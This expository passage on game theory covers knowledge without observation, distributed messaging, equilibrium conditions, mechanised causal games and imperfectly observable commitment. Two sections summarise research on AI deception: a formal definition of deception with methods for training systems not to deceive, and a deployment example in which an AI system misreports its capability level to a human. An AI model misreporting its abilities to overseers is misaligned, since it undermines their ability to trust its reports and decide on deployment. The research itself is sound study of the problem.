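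A second way to carry out the deviation test in the model is to add runs in which player 1 slips to the runs that the protocols allow, and check what player 2 still knows. If she sees footprints, her record in a run with a slip differs from her record in a run without one, so she knows his move in every run. If she relies on the card or on his payoffs, her record is the same in both runs, so she does not know his move in either, even though in one of them he did what she expected.

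### Messages and silence

Computers in a network are often far apart and learn about each other only through messages. *How processes learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1986) studies how much information has to flow before one computer can know something about another in an *asynchronous* system, which has no shared clock and no limit on how long a step or a message may take. In such a system, Bob can learn of an event at Alice's computer only if a chain of messages starts from Alice after the event and reaches him, possibly through other computers.

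The result extends to knowledge about knowledge. *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication* illustrates this with a third person, Charlie. For Charlie to know that Bob knows that Alice knows something, a chain must start from Alice, pass through Bob and reach Charlie.

Bob cannot know that the event has happened until a chain from it reaches him. Before then, removing the event and everything it could have influenced from the actual run leaves another possible run, in which Alice has not got that far yet. This run is possible because nothing limits delays. Bob's record is the same in both runs, so he does not know that the event has happened. Chandy and Misra base their proofs on this kind of sameness between histories, which they call isomorphism.

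The theorem is consistent with the hidden version, where player 2 knows player 1's move without receiving any message, because it is about *gaining* knowledge and she gains none. Every run that his protocol allows contains Left, so she knows from the start that he will choose Left. Without a clock or a message, she cannot find out whether he has moved yet.

Common knowledge is even harder to gain. Chandy and Misra showed that nobody can gain or lose it in a completely asynchronous system where messages may fail to arrive. Halpern and Yoram Moses generalise this in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, showing that uncertainty about exactly when a message will arrive prevents people from gaining common knowledge, even if the message is sure to arrive.

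People who share a clock can learn without messages. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives the example of two people with watches. When mine shows four o'clock, I learn that yours does too, which I did not know a minute earlier. To keep the link between learning and communication, the paper counts only knowledge of nondeterministic events, which the protocol does not settle in advance. My knowledge of your watch would fail the deviation test, because if your watch stopped at half past three, mine would still show four and I would be wrong about yours.

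A player can learn from not receiving a message if she has a clock and there is a limit on how long messages take to arrive. Suppose player 1 promises to phone player 2 by noon if he goes Right, and calls always get through. If the phone has not rung by noon, she can infer that he went Left. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport called such an unsent message a null message. Without a clock, she could infer nothing from the silence, because the call might still be on its way.

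In a causal graph, whether the phone rings by noon is a two-valued variable with an arrow into player 2's decision. She observes the silence and infers player 1's move. If he goes Right by mistake but keeps his promise to call, the phone rings and she still learns his actual move. Unlike footprints, the call depends on a second decision by player 1, who could break his promise.

Silence is harder to interpret when computers can crash. If only one computer was supposed to raise the alarm, its silence might mean that all is well or that it has crashed. *Silence* (2018) solves this for networks in which up to *f* computers may crash. It uses a "silent choir" of at least *f* + 1 computers that have the relevant information and all send nothing in the same round. At least one of them has not crashed and is therefore silent on purpose. According to *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*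 (2022), when no crash occurs, a silent choir is the only way to learn a distant computer's value without a chain of actual messages from it.

### What players must know for equilibrium

In a game with simultaneous moves, players cannot observe each other's actions before choosing. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, nevertheless begin by supposing that each player knows the others' actions, where "knows" means "assigns probability 1 to". If each player is also rational and knows their own payoffs, the actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing a best response to what the others actually do. Nobody needs to know that anybody else is rational.

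In one of their examples, two players, Rowena and Colin, each choose C or D. Both get 2 if they both choose C, 1 if they both choose D, and 0 if they differ. In one situation, each is certain that the other will choose D, so both choose D, which is an equilibrium. Rowena also thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin considers her equally likely to choose C or D. If he does, C would give him an expected payoff of 1 and D only 0.5, so his choice of D would be irrational. She is therefore certain of his action but not of his rationality, so she cannot have derived the action from his payoffs and rationality alone.

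Aumann and Brandenburger do not try to explain where her certainty comes from. They want to say of each player "simply that he does a, and believes b". But their result does restrict the kind of knowledge involved. To check that D and D form an equilibrium, we ask what Rowena would get if she switched to C while Colin stayed with D, which is 0. If Colin would know about her switch and respond by switching too, she would get 2. He would then be following the strategy "copy Rowena", which is available only if her action, or some effect of it, reaches him before he chooses.

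Their main theorems require players to know each other's *conjectures*, the probabilities that each player gives to the others' actions, rather than the actions themselves. If two players both know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form an equilibrium when each is read as a randomised strategy for the player it is about. Suppose Colin gives positive probability to Rowena's choosing C. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so C must be a best response to that conjecture. The same holds for every action to which either player gives positive probability.

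In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player can think the other is 50% likely to show heads, and know that the other thinks the same about them, without knowing which side the other will show. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest a realistic case of knowing what another person thinks but not what they will do. A car buyer may know the statistics a salesman has on how customers bargain, and therefore know what he expects of her.

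With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players must have a common prior, meaning their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. The conjectures must also be common knowledge. To show why, Aumann and Brandenburger add a third player, Matt, who bets on a game of matching pennies. He can take 2 for certain, or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and he should take the 2. But Matt may give each coin a 50% chance of heads and still think they will match 75% of the time. He then values the bet at 2.25 and rationally takes it. This can happen even when all three players know each other's conjectures, have a common prior, and have common knowledge of the payoffs and of everybody's rationality.

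All of these conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, because players who know very little about each other can still end up in one by accident.

### Can anybody know a free choice in advance?

If player 2 already knows that player 1 will go Left, player 1 may seem to have no real choice. Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, raises a related worry about a player's knowledge of his own choice. He starts from an argument that identical, rational players should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Whether or not that argument is sound, he thinks it points to a possible inconsistency in the standard models of knowledge and decision, and he advises modellers not to assume that players know their own choices.

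Partition models usually assume that a player knows his own action, since his action is the same throughout his cell. But to decide between Left and Right, player 1 has to consider what would happen if he went Right. If he already knows that he will go Left, his cell contains no situation in which he goes Right, so he has nothing in the model to compare with going Left. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this problem was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

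Self-prediction can also become circular. A player might reason that since he always chooses the best action and is going to choose Right, Right must be best. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposes a principle of acyclicity to block paradoxical reasoning in which a choosing agent refers to himself.

These arguments concern the person who is choosing, so they do not prevent player 2 from predicting player 1. In a passage that Bonanno quotes, Gilboa says that a person can also be quite sure today that she will not decide to jump out of a window tomorrow, because we can treat tomorrow's decision as that of a different agent. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker likewise treats other people's actions as facts about an uncertain world, like chance events and natural disasters. He calls what a player knows about her own choice "active knowledge" and what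 she knows about other people's choices "passive knowledge".

Aumann and Brandenburger reply to the more general worry that a model which includes the players' actions leaves them no freedom. Each player can do whatever he wants, and the description of the situation includes what he does. If player 1 had gone Right, the situation would have been different, and player 2 would not have known that he went Left. If she knows that he goes Left, then he does go Left, but it does not follow that he could not have gone Right.

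The remaining problem is how player 1 can consider Right if he is sure that he will go Left. One solution is to separate what a player believes will happen from what he could bring about. Player 1 may be sure that he will go Left while Right remains causally open to him. To evaluate Right, he considers the most similar situation in which he takes it. The model must then specify what player 2 does in that situation. Stalnaker answers that in a simultaneous game one player's choice cannot influence the other's beliefs or actions, so her action should stay the same. Bonanno states this as the condition that a player's beliefs about what the others choose do not change when he imagines choosing differently. In terms of the deviation test, the player assumes that if he deviated, nobody's knowledge of his action would change to match.

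Bonanno also describes how to avoid the problem by modeling what a player believes before he has decided. Player 1 then believes that Left would give him 2 and Right would give him 1, but doesn't predict which he will choose. Once he has chosen, we can compare his choice with those beliefs and judge whether it was rational.

A player can be wrong about whether her opponent would respond to her choice. Bonanno imagines a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer that receives her choice and copies it. Mutual cooperation gives each side 2, and mutual defection gives each side 1. She thinks her opponent will defect whatever she does, so she defects and gets 1, although cooperating would have given her 2. Bonanno still counts her choice as rational, because rationality depends on what she believes would happen.

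The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn disputes that a player must hold the other's action fixed. He argues that two players can see their choices as having a common cause, so that each choice is evidence about the other without influencing it. Bonanno concludes that a player who expects the other to match her choice may have far-fetched beliefs, but not necessarily irrational ones.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. Somebody has already predicted her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if they predicted she would take that box alone. *Contingent free choice* (2019) argues that the answer depends on what we mean by a free choice. If a choice is *independent*, the contents of the closed box would be the same whichever option she took, so she should take both boxes. If it is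 *contingent*, the prediction would have been different had she chosen differently, so she should take only the closed box.

The deviation test assumes that choices are independent, because intervening on an action doesn't change its causes. If choices are contingent, player 1 would have gone Right only if the card had read "Right", so what player 2 learned from the card would still have matched player 1's choice. The footprints would show which way player 1 went whether choices are independent or contingent.

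## How does a causal model represent players reasoning about each other?

In the hidden version of the matching example, forcing player 1 to go Right does not change what player 2 does. But if his payoffs had favoured Right, and she had known it, she would have gone Right too. Her choice therefore depends on something about him that the example's graph leaves out. Hammond and colleagues add a second layer of variables to show such dependences, and call the result a *mechanised game*.

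### A second layer of variables

Every variable in the causal game gets one new parent. For a decision, the new parent is a variable whose value is the player's decision rule, such as "Left", "Right" or "Left nine times out of ten". For a chance variable or a payoff, the new parent is the table that governs it. In the job market model, one of these tables gives the probability that a worker is hard-working.

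The modeller then draws arrows between the new variables. These arrows run only into decision rules, because players choose their rules, while the tables are given. An arrow from a payoff table to a rule means the player takes those payoffs into account when choosing the rule. An arrow from Ann's rule to Bob's means Bob takes Ann's strategy into account when choosing his own.

These arrows can form a loop, unlike those in the original graph. In the job market model, the worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university. A graph with a loop can have several solutions. Here each solution is an equilibrium, and the job market model has several.

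### Rationality relations

The arrows into a rule show what the player considers, but not how the player chooses. A *rationality relation* supplies this. For every combination of values that the rule's parents can take, it gives the set of rules that the player might choose. It gives a set because a player can be indifferent between several rules. If m stands for the other rules and all the tables, the usual relation is best response:

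r(m) = { π : no other rule gives the player a higher expected payoff than π, given m }

Strategies that satisfy every player's relation form a *rational outcome* of the game, where "rational" means only that players choose in the way the model specifies. If each player has only one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. The modeller can choose a stricter relation, such as one that matches subgame perfection, or a looser one that lets a player use any rule close enough to the best. Hammond and colleagues point out that a relation could also describe players who act at random.

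### When one player's rule matters to another's

Player 1's rule is *relevant* to player 2's if changing his rule, and nothing else, can change the set of rules that are rational for her. The definition is the same for payoff tables and probabilities. A variable M is relevant to a player's rule if there are two settings m and m′ that differ only in M, and

r(m) ≠ r(m′).

Only relevant variables need an arrow into the rule. Hammond and colleagues prove that, for best responses, the modeller can find these arrows from the structure of the original graph alone, without looking at any payoffs.

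In the hidden version of the matching example, player 2's best rule is Left if player 1's rule is Left, and Right if his rule is Right. His rule is therefore relevant to hers. Her own payoff table is relevant too, because she would choose differently if she were paid for not matching. His payoff table has no direct arrow to her rule: once we fix his rule as Left, her best response is Left however much he gets. Nothing about player 2 is relevant to player 1, whose payoff does not depend on her. Write Π1 and Π2 for the two rules, and Θ1 and Θ2 for the two payoff tables:

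```
Θ1 ----> Π1 ----> Π2 <---- Θ2      rules and payoff tables
|        |        |        |
v        v        v        v
U1 <---- D1       D2 ----> U2      moves and payoffs
         |                 ^
         +-----------------+
```

The arrows in the top row represent Player 2's reasoning. She infers Player 1's rule from his payoffs and uses it to choose her own. No arrow connects the two moves in the bottom row because she does not observe his move.

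In the open version, an arrow runs from D1 to D2. Suppose player 2 wants to respond well to every move, including moves that player 1 never makes. "Copy player 1" is then her best rule whatever his strategy is, so she does not need to know his strategy, and the arrow from Π1 to Π2 disappears. Koller and Milch used this demanding standard when they introduced the idea as *strategic relevance*. If player 2 only needs a plain best response, the arrow stays, but only because "always Left" is as good as "copy" if he never goes Right and worse if he sometimes does.

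The model thus represents observation as an arrow between events and strategic inference as an arrow between rules. The arrow between rules does not show how player 2 came to know player 1's rule. She may have reasoned from his payoffs, played against him for years, or heard about his plans from a friend.

### Changes before and after the players choose

In a mechanised game, an intervention made before the players choose their strategies acts on a different layer from one made afterwards. Suppose somebody forces player 1 to play Right in the hidden version.

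If this happens after the players have chosen their strategies, the intervention sets D1 and deletes the arrow from Π1 to D1, but leaves Π1 at "Left". Player 2's rule is still a response to "Left", so she plays Left, and he gets 1 and she gets 0.

If the intervention happens before player 2 chooses a policy, it sets Π1 to "Right" and deletes the arrow from player 1's payoffs to Π1. The arrow from Π1 to Π2 remains, so player 2 adapts and plays Right. Each player gets 1.

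In the open version, the result can also depend on which equilibrium the players had reached:

| Player 1 is forced to play Right | Hidden version | Open version, player 2 copies | Open version, player 2 always plays Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| After strategies are chosen | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Before strategies are chosen | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 copies the move she sees, it makes no difference whether anybody warned her. If she always plays Left, she responds wrongly when she sees Right, because her strategy was never tested against that move.

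The job market model has another case of this, with a larger loss. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, no worker goes to university, and the firm would hire only non-graduates. This is an equilibrium because the firm never meets a graduate. If somebody then forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm sees the degree and rejects the worker, whose expected payoff is −1.5. If the firm knows about the intervention before it chooses its rule, it hires graduates, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

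Imposing a rule on a player is also different from learning which rule the player follows. Hammond and colleagues imagine a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. No equilibrium of the original game contains this rule, so nobody who assumes equilibrium could discover that the worker is following it, but an outsider can impose it. If the firm knows about the lottery, it also knows that a degree no longer indicates temperament, so it hires everybody. The worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

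"Before" means that every player knows about the intervention when choosing a strategy, and "after" means that none of them do, regardless of when the intervention takes place.

### Changes that only some players see

Often one player knows about a change and another does not. Mishra and colleagues handle this by making the changes in stages. Players who will not see the next change choose their rules first, and those rules then stay fixed.

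Suppose somebody reverses player 1's payoffs in the hidden version, so that he gets 1 for Left and 2 for Right. If both players know about the change, both go Right and get 2 and 1. If neither knows, both go Left and get 1 each. If only player 1 knows, he goes Right, but player 2 goes Left because she reasons correctly from his old payoffs, and they get 2 and 0.

A player can also gain by revealing a rule. Mishra and colleagues use a game in which the follower does not see the leader's move (the leader's payoff comes first):

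| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives the leader 2. If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower learns of it, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3. Committing to a coin toss between Top and Bottom raises the leader's expected payoff to 3.5. The best commitment is to play Top with probability two-thirds. The follower is then indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader's expected payoff is about 3.67 if the follower chooses Right.

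With the coin toss, the follower knows the leader's rule but not the move. Commitment helps the leader only if it affects the follower's rule. If the leader commits to Bottom in secret, the follower still plays Left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their payoff table gives 1.)

### Belief as acting on an observation

A mechanised game shows what a player's rule depends on, but it has no variable for what the player thinks. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues propose to define belief by behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A player believes a proposition if

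- she acts as though she had observed that it is true, and
- she would have acted differently if she had observed that it is false.

The second condition concerns what would have happened in the same play of the game if one thing had been different. The definition therefore uses *structural causal games*, in which all randomness comes from separate background variables. The values of these variables and the players' strategies together determine everything else in the game.

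In the hidden version of the matching example, player 2 plays Left. We can assume that if she had observed player 1's move, she would have copied it. By the definition, she therefore believes that he went Left. If his hand slips and he goes Right, she still believes he went Left, and is wrong. The definition does not distinguish between beliefs based on inference and beliefs based on observation.

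Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows its type and either holds its ground or retreats. The attacker sees only this move and then decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for holding its ground if strong or retreating if weak.

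In one equilibrium, the defender always holds its ground, and the attacker attacks only after a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 by holding its ground and would get 1 by retreating. When the defender is weak, it holds its ground and the attacker stays away. The attacker would also have stayed away if it had observed that the defender was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the defender was weak. The attacker therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

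The attacker is not certain of this. Both types hold their ground, so the attacker learns nothing from the move and still gives a 10% chance to the defender being weak. This counts as belief under the definition because a 90% probability is enough to determine what the attacker does. The probability needed depends on the stakes. A person who takes an umbrella when there is a 30% chance of rain, but would leave it at home if she knew it would stay dry, meets both conditions for believing that it will rain. Most people would say that she doesn't believe it and is just being careful.

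The definition also fails when a player would do the same thing whatever they observed. The defender observes its own type, but holds its ground whether it is strong or weak. The second condition is therefore never met, so by the definition the defender has no belief about its own strength. Similarly, if player 2 were rewarded for playing Left whatever player 1 did, she could watch his move and still, by the definition, have no belief about it.

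This matters for Sahbane and colleagues' definition of deception. The defender deceives the attacker about a proposition if it intentionally causes the attacker's decision, the attacker falsely believes the proposition, and the defender does not believe it. They conclude that a weak defender deceives the attacker about being strong. The weak defender causes the decision intentionally, because it would retreat if it were sure that no attack was coming. But it counts as not believing it is strong only because it holds its ground whether it is strong or weak. A defender that honestly mistook itself for strong, and behaved the same way, would also meet this requirement.

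Sahbane and colleagues tested methods for training AI systems not to deceive. One method removes the information link from the defender's move to the attacker's decision during training, so the defender gains nothing by looking strong and learns to retreat when weak. In a second game, the sender can earn a payoff only by influencing the receiver, so the same method leaves the sender with nothing to learn. Another method, which rejects any new strategy that a test identifies as deceptive, produced the best honest strategy in both games.

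### When players have different models of the game

Hammond and colleagues assume that all the players know the values in the tables, which they describe as a common-prior assumption. They say that relaxing it would bring complications they do not address. In real conflicts, though, people may disagree about what game they are in, even when they have observed the same things.

Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, let players have different models of the game and conflicting beliefs about each other. They also cite the economist Roger Myerson's result that a finite game with inconsistent beliefs can be converted into one with consistent beliefs by changing the payoff functions so that every player's expected payoffs stay the same. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, say that Gal and Pfeffer's framework assumes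 a common prior, although Gal and Pfeffer discuss dropping that assumption.

Foxabbott and colleagues define a *subjective model* as a causal graph with its tables, plus the probabilities that each player assigns to the various subjective models. Because those models also contain players' beliefs, the definition covers what Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks, and so on to any depth.

The example is an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its level, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human can observe the true level, and gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. But the system's model is wrong about the human's payoffs and about an information link. The system thinks that the human sees only the report, wants to deploy a system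 with low capabilities, and shares this model.

No common prior can produce these beliefs. With a common prior, the prior probability of each model has to equal the average probability that any given player assigns to it:

p(true model) = p(true model) × 0 + p(mistaken model) × 0 = 0

The zeros occur because the system assigns the true model zero probability in both cases. The prior would also have to assign it zero probability, but then the human could not be certain of it.

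A Nash equilibrium still exists in such games, but it permits odd behaviour. The human gives the mistaken model probability zero, so any plan for acting in that model, even a random one, is a best response. The system thinks the mistaken model is the real game, so in equilibrium it may have to expect the human to act at random there, although it has no reason to expect this from a human it considers rational.

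Foxabbott and colleagues instead cut off the chain of beliefs at some depth and work upwards. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects truthful reports. It then predicts that the human will deploy it only after a report of low capabilities, so it always reports low. The human foresees this, checks the true level, and deploys only if the report is true. When capabilities are high, the system is therefore not deployed. On average, the system gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human gets 0.9. If the system had known the real game, it would have told the truth, and each would have got 1.

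The answer depends on the belief at the bottom of the chain, which the modeller must supply. If the system thought the human expected every report to be the opposite of the truth, it would conclude that the human deploys after a report of high capabilities. It would therefore always report high, but the human would deploy it only 10% of the time, and its average payoff would fall to −0.8.

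## If a player is certain of an action, does it matter whether it was seen?

In the matching example, player 1 goes Left whether or not player 2 can see him. In other games, the first mover's choice depends on whether the second mover can see it, so the second mover's certainty about the action cannot replace seeing it.

The standard case comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work on two firms that sell the same product. Each firm decides how much to produce, and extra output from either lowers the price for both. If one firm visibly commits to a large output first, the other does best to produce less. In 1960 Thomas Schelling extended the idea to military conflicts and social life, where a player can also gain by committing to an action before others choose.

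Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, reduce the story to two quantities for each firm. The leader chooses between C and a larger quantity, L. The follower chooses between C and a smaller quantity, F. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays F |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader plays L** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

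If the follower cannot see the leader's move, C is better for him whatever she does, because he gets 6 instead of 4 or 10 instead of 7. He therefore plays C, her best response is C, and each gets 6.

If the follower can see the move, she answers C with C and L with F. The leader foresees both replies, so he plays L, which gives him 7, rather than C, which gives him 6. His gain of 1 from moving first in full view is the *value of commitment*. The follower gets 2 instead of 6.

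A player can lose by seeing more. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, following a 1991 paper by Abraham Neyman, explain that this happens because moving from the hidden game to the open one changes what both players know. If the follower watched in secret, the leader would still play C and she would still get 6. She loses in the open game because the leader knows that she will see his move.

### Certain of L without seeing it

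Suppose now that the follower cannot see the move but is certain that it is L, perhaps because the leader promised it or has always chosen it before. She plays F and gets 2, as she would if she had seen the move, so being certain of it is worth as much to her as seeing it.

It matters to the leader whether the follower sees his action or is only certain of it. If he switches from L to C while she is watching, she switches to C as well, and he gets 6 instead of 7. If she is only certain that he plays L, she goes on playing F when he switches, and he gets 10. He therefore gains by switching, and her certainty would be mistaken. L cannot be an equilibrium action in the hidden game, however confident she is. In the open game, he never plays C because she would reply with C, and she can plan that reply only if she can tell when he has played C.

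She does not have to see the move. Any evidence that passes the deviation test, such as the footprints in the snow, would also keep him at L. His promises, habits and payoffs fail that test.

### A signal that is almost always right

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower sees the leader's move with a small chance of error. In the game above, she now receives either "signal L" or "signal C", and the signal is wrong with probability ε, whichever move he makes. We can look for equilibria in pure strategies, in which nobody randomises.

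Suppose there is one in which the leader plays L. In equilibrium the follower is right about his strategy, so she gives L a probability of 1 before any signal arrives. If she then receives signal C, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(L | signal C) = (1 × ε) / (1 × ε + 0 × (1 − ε)) = 1

She concludes that the signal is wrong and plays F. Since she plays F after either signal, the leader can switch to C and get 10. Therefore, there is no equilibrium with L.

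Now suppose he plays C. She is certain of C, so she ignores the signal again and plays C herself. He would get only 4 by switching to L, so he stays with C. Both playing C is the only pure equilibrium, and its outcome is the same as in the hidden game. The argument does not depend on the size of ε, so an error rate of one in a million removes the leader's advantage as completely as an error rate of one in ten.

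At ε = 0 the formula becomes 0/0. A perfect signal C cannot occur if the leader has played L, so a follower who receives it must conclude that he deviated. Once an error is possible, she can instead conclude that the signal is wrong, and she must do so because she is certain of his strategy. Bagwell therefore assumes that every signal can follow every action. A signal that could only follow C would prove a deviation, and he could not rely on the follower to ignore it.

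The leader's move causes the noisy signal, and an information link carries the signal to the follower's decision. She ignores it because she has already inferred the move from his strategy, and he then exploits the fact that she ignores it.

### Leaving the follower in doubt

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomise. If the leader occasionally plays C, the follower is no longer certain of L, and the signal tells her something.

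If she gives L a probability of μ, she expects 2μ + 4(1 − μ) from F and μ + 6(1 − μ) from C, so F is better when μ is above 2/3.

In the equilibrium that interests van Damme and Hurkens, she always plays F after signal L and randomises after signal C. She is willing to randomise only if she is indifferent, so after signal C the probability of L must be exactly 2/3. In other words, a wrong signal about L has to be twice as likely as a right signal about C. If λ is the probability that the leader plays L,

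λε = 2(1 − λ)(1 − ε), which gives λ = 2(1 − ε) / (2 − ε).

The leader must be indifferent as well. Let q be the probability that she plays F after signal C. His expected payoff from L is on the left, and from C on the right:

7 − 3ε(1 − q) = 6 + 4[ε + (1 − ε)q], which gives q = (1 − 7ε) / (4 − 7ε).

With 1% noise, he plays L about 99.5% of the time, and she plays F after signal C about 24% of the time. He expects about 6.98, almost the full 7 that he would get with perfect observation. There is also a third equilibrium, close to the outcome of the hidden game:

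| Equilibrium at 1% noise | Leader plays L | Follower plays F after signal L | Follower plays F after signal C | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 6 |
| Mixed, close to C | 2% | 68% | never | 6.03 |
| Mixed, close to L | 99.5% | always | 24% | 6.98 |

The 24% looks odd because the signal is right 99 times in 100, yet the follower often acts as if signal C were false. If she always believed signal C, playing C would earn the leader only about 6, and he would stop playing it. Every signal C would then be an error, so she would ignore it, and Bagwell's argument would apply again. By playing F often enough after signal C, she makes the leader willing to play C occasionally, which keeps the signal informative.

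Both mixed equilibria disappear from this game if the signal is wrong more than one time in seven. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computes the equilibria of Bagwell's own example, in which commitment raises the leader's payoff from 4 to 5. That game also has three equilibria when the signal is 99% accurate, and the one with a high chance of commitment exists as long as accuracy is at least 75%.

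Results differ on which of the three equilibria the players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two existing theories of how rational players choose among equilibria, and the combination selects the one close to L. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite a 2000 study by Oechssler and Schlag, in which almost all the learning and evolutionary processes examined lead to the outcome of the hidden game. It is mathematically possible for the leader's advantage to survive a little noise, but not guaranteed.

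The results are similar with more players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that a pure equilibrium of the noiseless game may not survive small noise. They also prove that for generic payoffs (roughly, those without exact ties or other coincidences), the game with small noise has equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game. Bhaskar replies in *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* that this approximation fails in a class of games where the payoff from a commitment depends on prices that other people set from a continuous range.

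### Paying to look

Observation can also be accurate but costly. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studies followers who can pay a fee to see the leader's action perfectly, and who see nothing if they don't pay. In any pure equilibrium, the follower doesn't pay even a tiny fee, because she already knows what the leader's strategy prescribes. The leader knows that she won't look, so he plays C, and the value of commitment is lost.

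A mixed equilibrium again restores it. Suppose the fee is 0.02 in the game above, and a follower who doesn't look plays F. Looking helps her only if the leader has played C, because she can then reply with C and get 6 instead of 4. If he plays C 1% of the time, looking gains her 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 on average, which exactly covers the fee, so she is willing to look some of the time.

The leader gets 7 from L whether the follower looks or not. From C he gets 6 if she looks and 10 if she doesn't. He is indifferent between L and C when she looks three times out of four, because 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7. His expected payoff is therefore the same as if she always saw his move for free. A follower who pays to simulate the leader, instead of looking at what he did, faces a related problem.

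This equilibrium needs a leader who is willing to randomise. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) describes games in which the leader is never willing to do so. In a contest, two players spend money or effort to win a prize. For example, two lobby groups might spend money on a vote in parliament, and each group's chance of winning might equal its share of the total spending. Suppose winning is worth 300 to the leader and 200 to the follower.

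If neither player sees what the other spends, the leader spends 72 and the follower 48, and the leader expects a net gain of 108. If the follower can see his spending for free, he raises it to 112.5, which discourages her. She spends only 37.5, and his expected net gain rises to 112.5. Now suppose there is a small fee for looking, and she is so certain he will spend 112.5 that she doesn't pay it. She would still spend 37.5 whatever he did, so he would do best to cut his spending to about 69, for an expected net gain of about 125. She therefore can't count on him to spend 112.5, and both go back to spending 72 and 48.

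If the leader randomised, the follower would have a reason to look, but in Morgan and Várdy's contests he won't randomise. He can spend any amount, and whatever he expects the follower to do, exactly one amount is best for him. The value of commitment therefore disappears in every equilibrium, including mixed ones, however small the fee for looking.

Morgan and Várdy find the opposite result when the follower can pay to see the *effect* of the leader's effort. They call this case a tournament and give the example of a long jump, where the second jumper sees how far the first one jumped but not how hard he tried. In a causal graph, the distance has two parents, the first jumper's effort and luck. The second jumper can infer the first jumper's effort from his strategy, but no strategy determines luck, so she still doesn't know the distance and will pay a small fee to learn it. His effort then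 influences her through the distance she sees, and the full value of commitment returns. Morgan and Várdy suggest that in lobbying, outsiders can easily learn that a group has hired an expensive firm, but nobody learns how well the money worked until the vote.

So the follower's ability to infer the leader's action removes his advantage only if the action is all she could learn by looking. When she could also learn something she cannot infer, she looks for that reason and learns about his action too.

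Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, objects that Morgan and Várdy allow only perfect observation or none. In Pelosse's contest the follower chooses how accurate a signal to buy, and perfect accuracy costs more than anybody would pay. When the leader is the favourite to win, there is an equilibrium in which he randomises and earns more than he would if observation were free and perfect, so a leader may benefit from being seen a little unclearly. This result depends on the leader sticking to his random plan. Pelosse suggests picturing a leader who delegates the choice of effort to a trustworthy third party, which is a kind of commitment.

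### Equilibrium beliefs and observed facts

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer accept the mathematics of these results but doubt that it applies to real leaders and followers. They first measure what the follower gains from seeing the leader's move. Comparing her earnings in the hidden and open games would mix this gain with the effect of the leader's reaction, so they combine the two into one game in which chance decides whether she can see the move. She finds out whether she can, but the leader knows only the probability *p* that she can. The *value of information* is the difference between what the follower earns when she sees the move and what she earns when she doesn't, in the same equilibrium.

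Whether C or L is an equilibrium action now depends on *p*. Suppose the leader plays C, so that a follower who cannot see also plays C. If he switches to L, he gets 7 from a follower who sees it and 4 from one who doesn't. He has no reason to switch if

6 ≥ 7p + 4(1 − p), which means p ≤ 2/3.

Suppose instead that he plays L, so that a follower who cannot see plays F. If he switches to C, he gets 6 from a follower who sees it and 10 from one who doesn't. He stays with L if

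7 ≥ 6p + 10(1 − p), which means p ≥ 3/4.

When *p* = 0.8, a follower who cannot see the move is certain of L, plays F, and is right. She has the same evidence as the follower in the hidden game, who was mistaken to be certain of L. Her inference is reliable here because the leader keeps to L, knowing that four times out of five he faces a follower who would see him switch.

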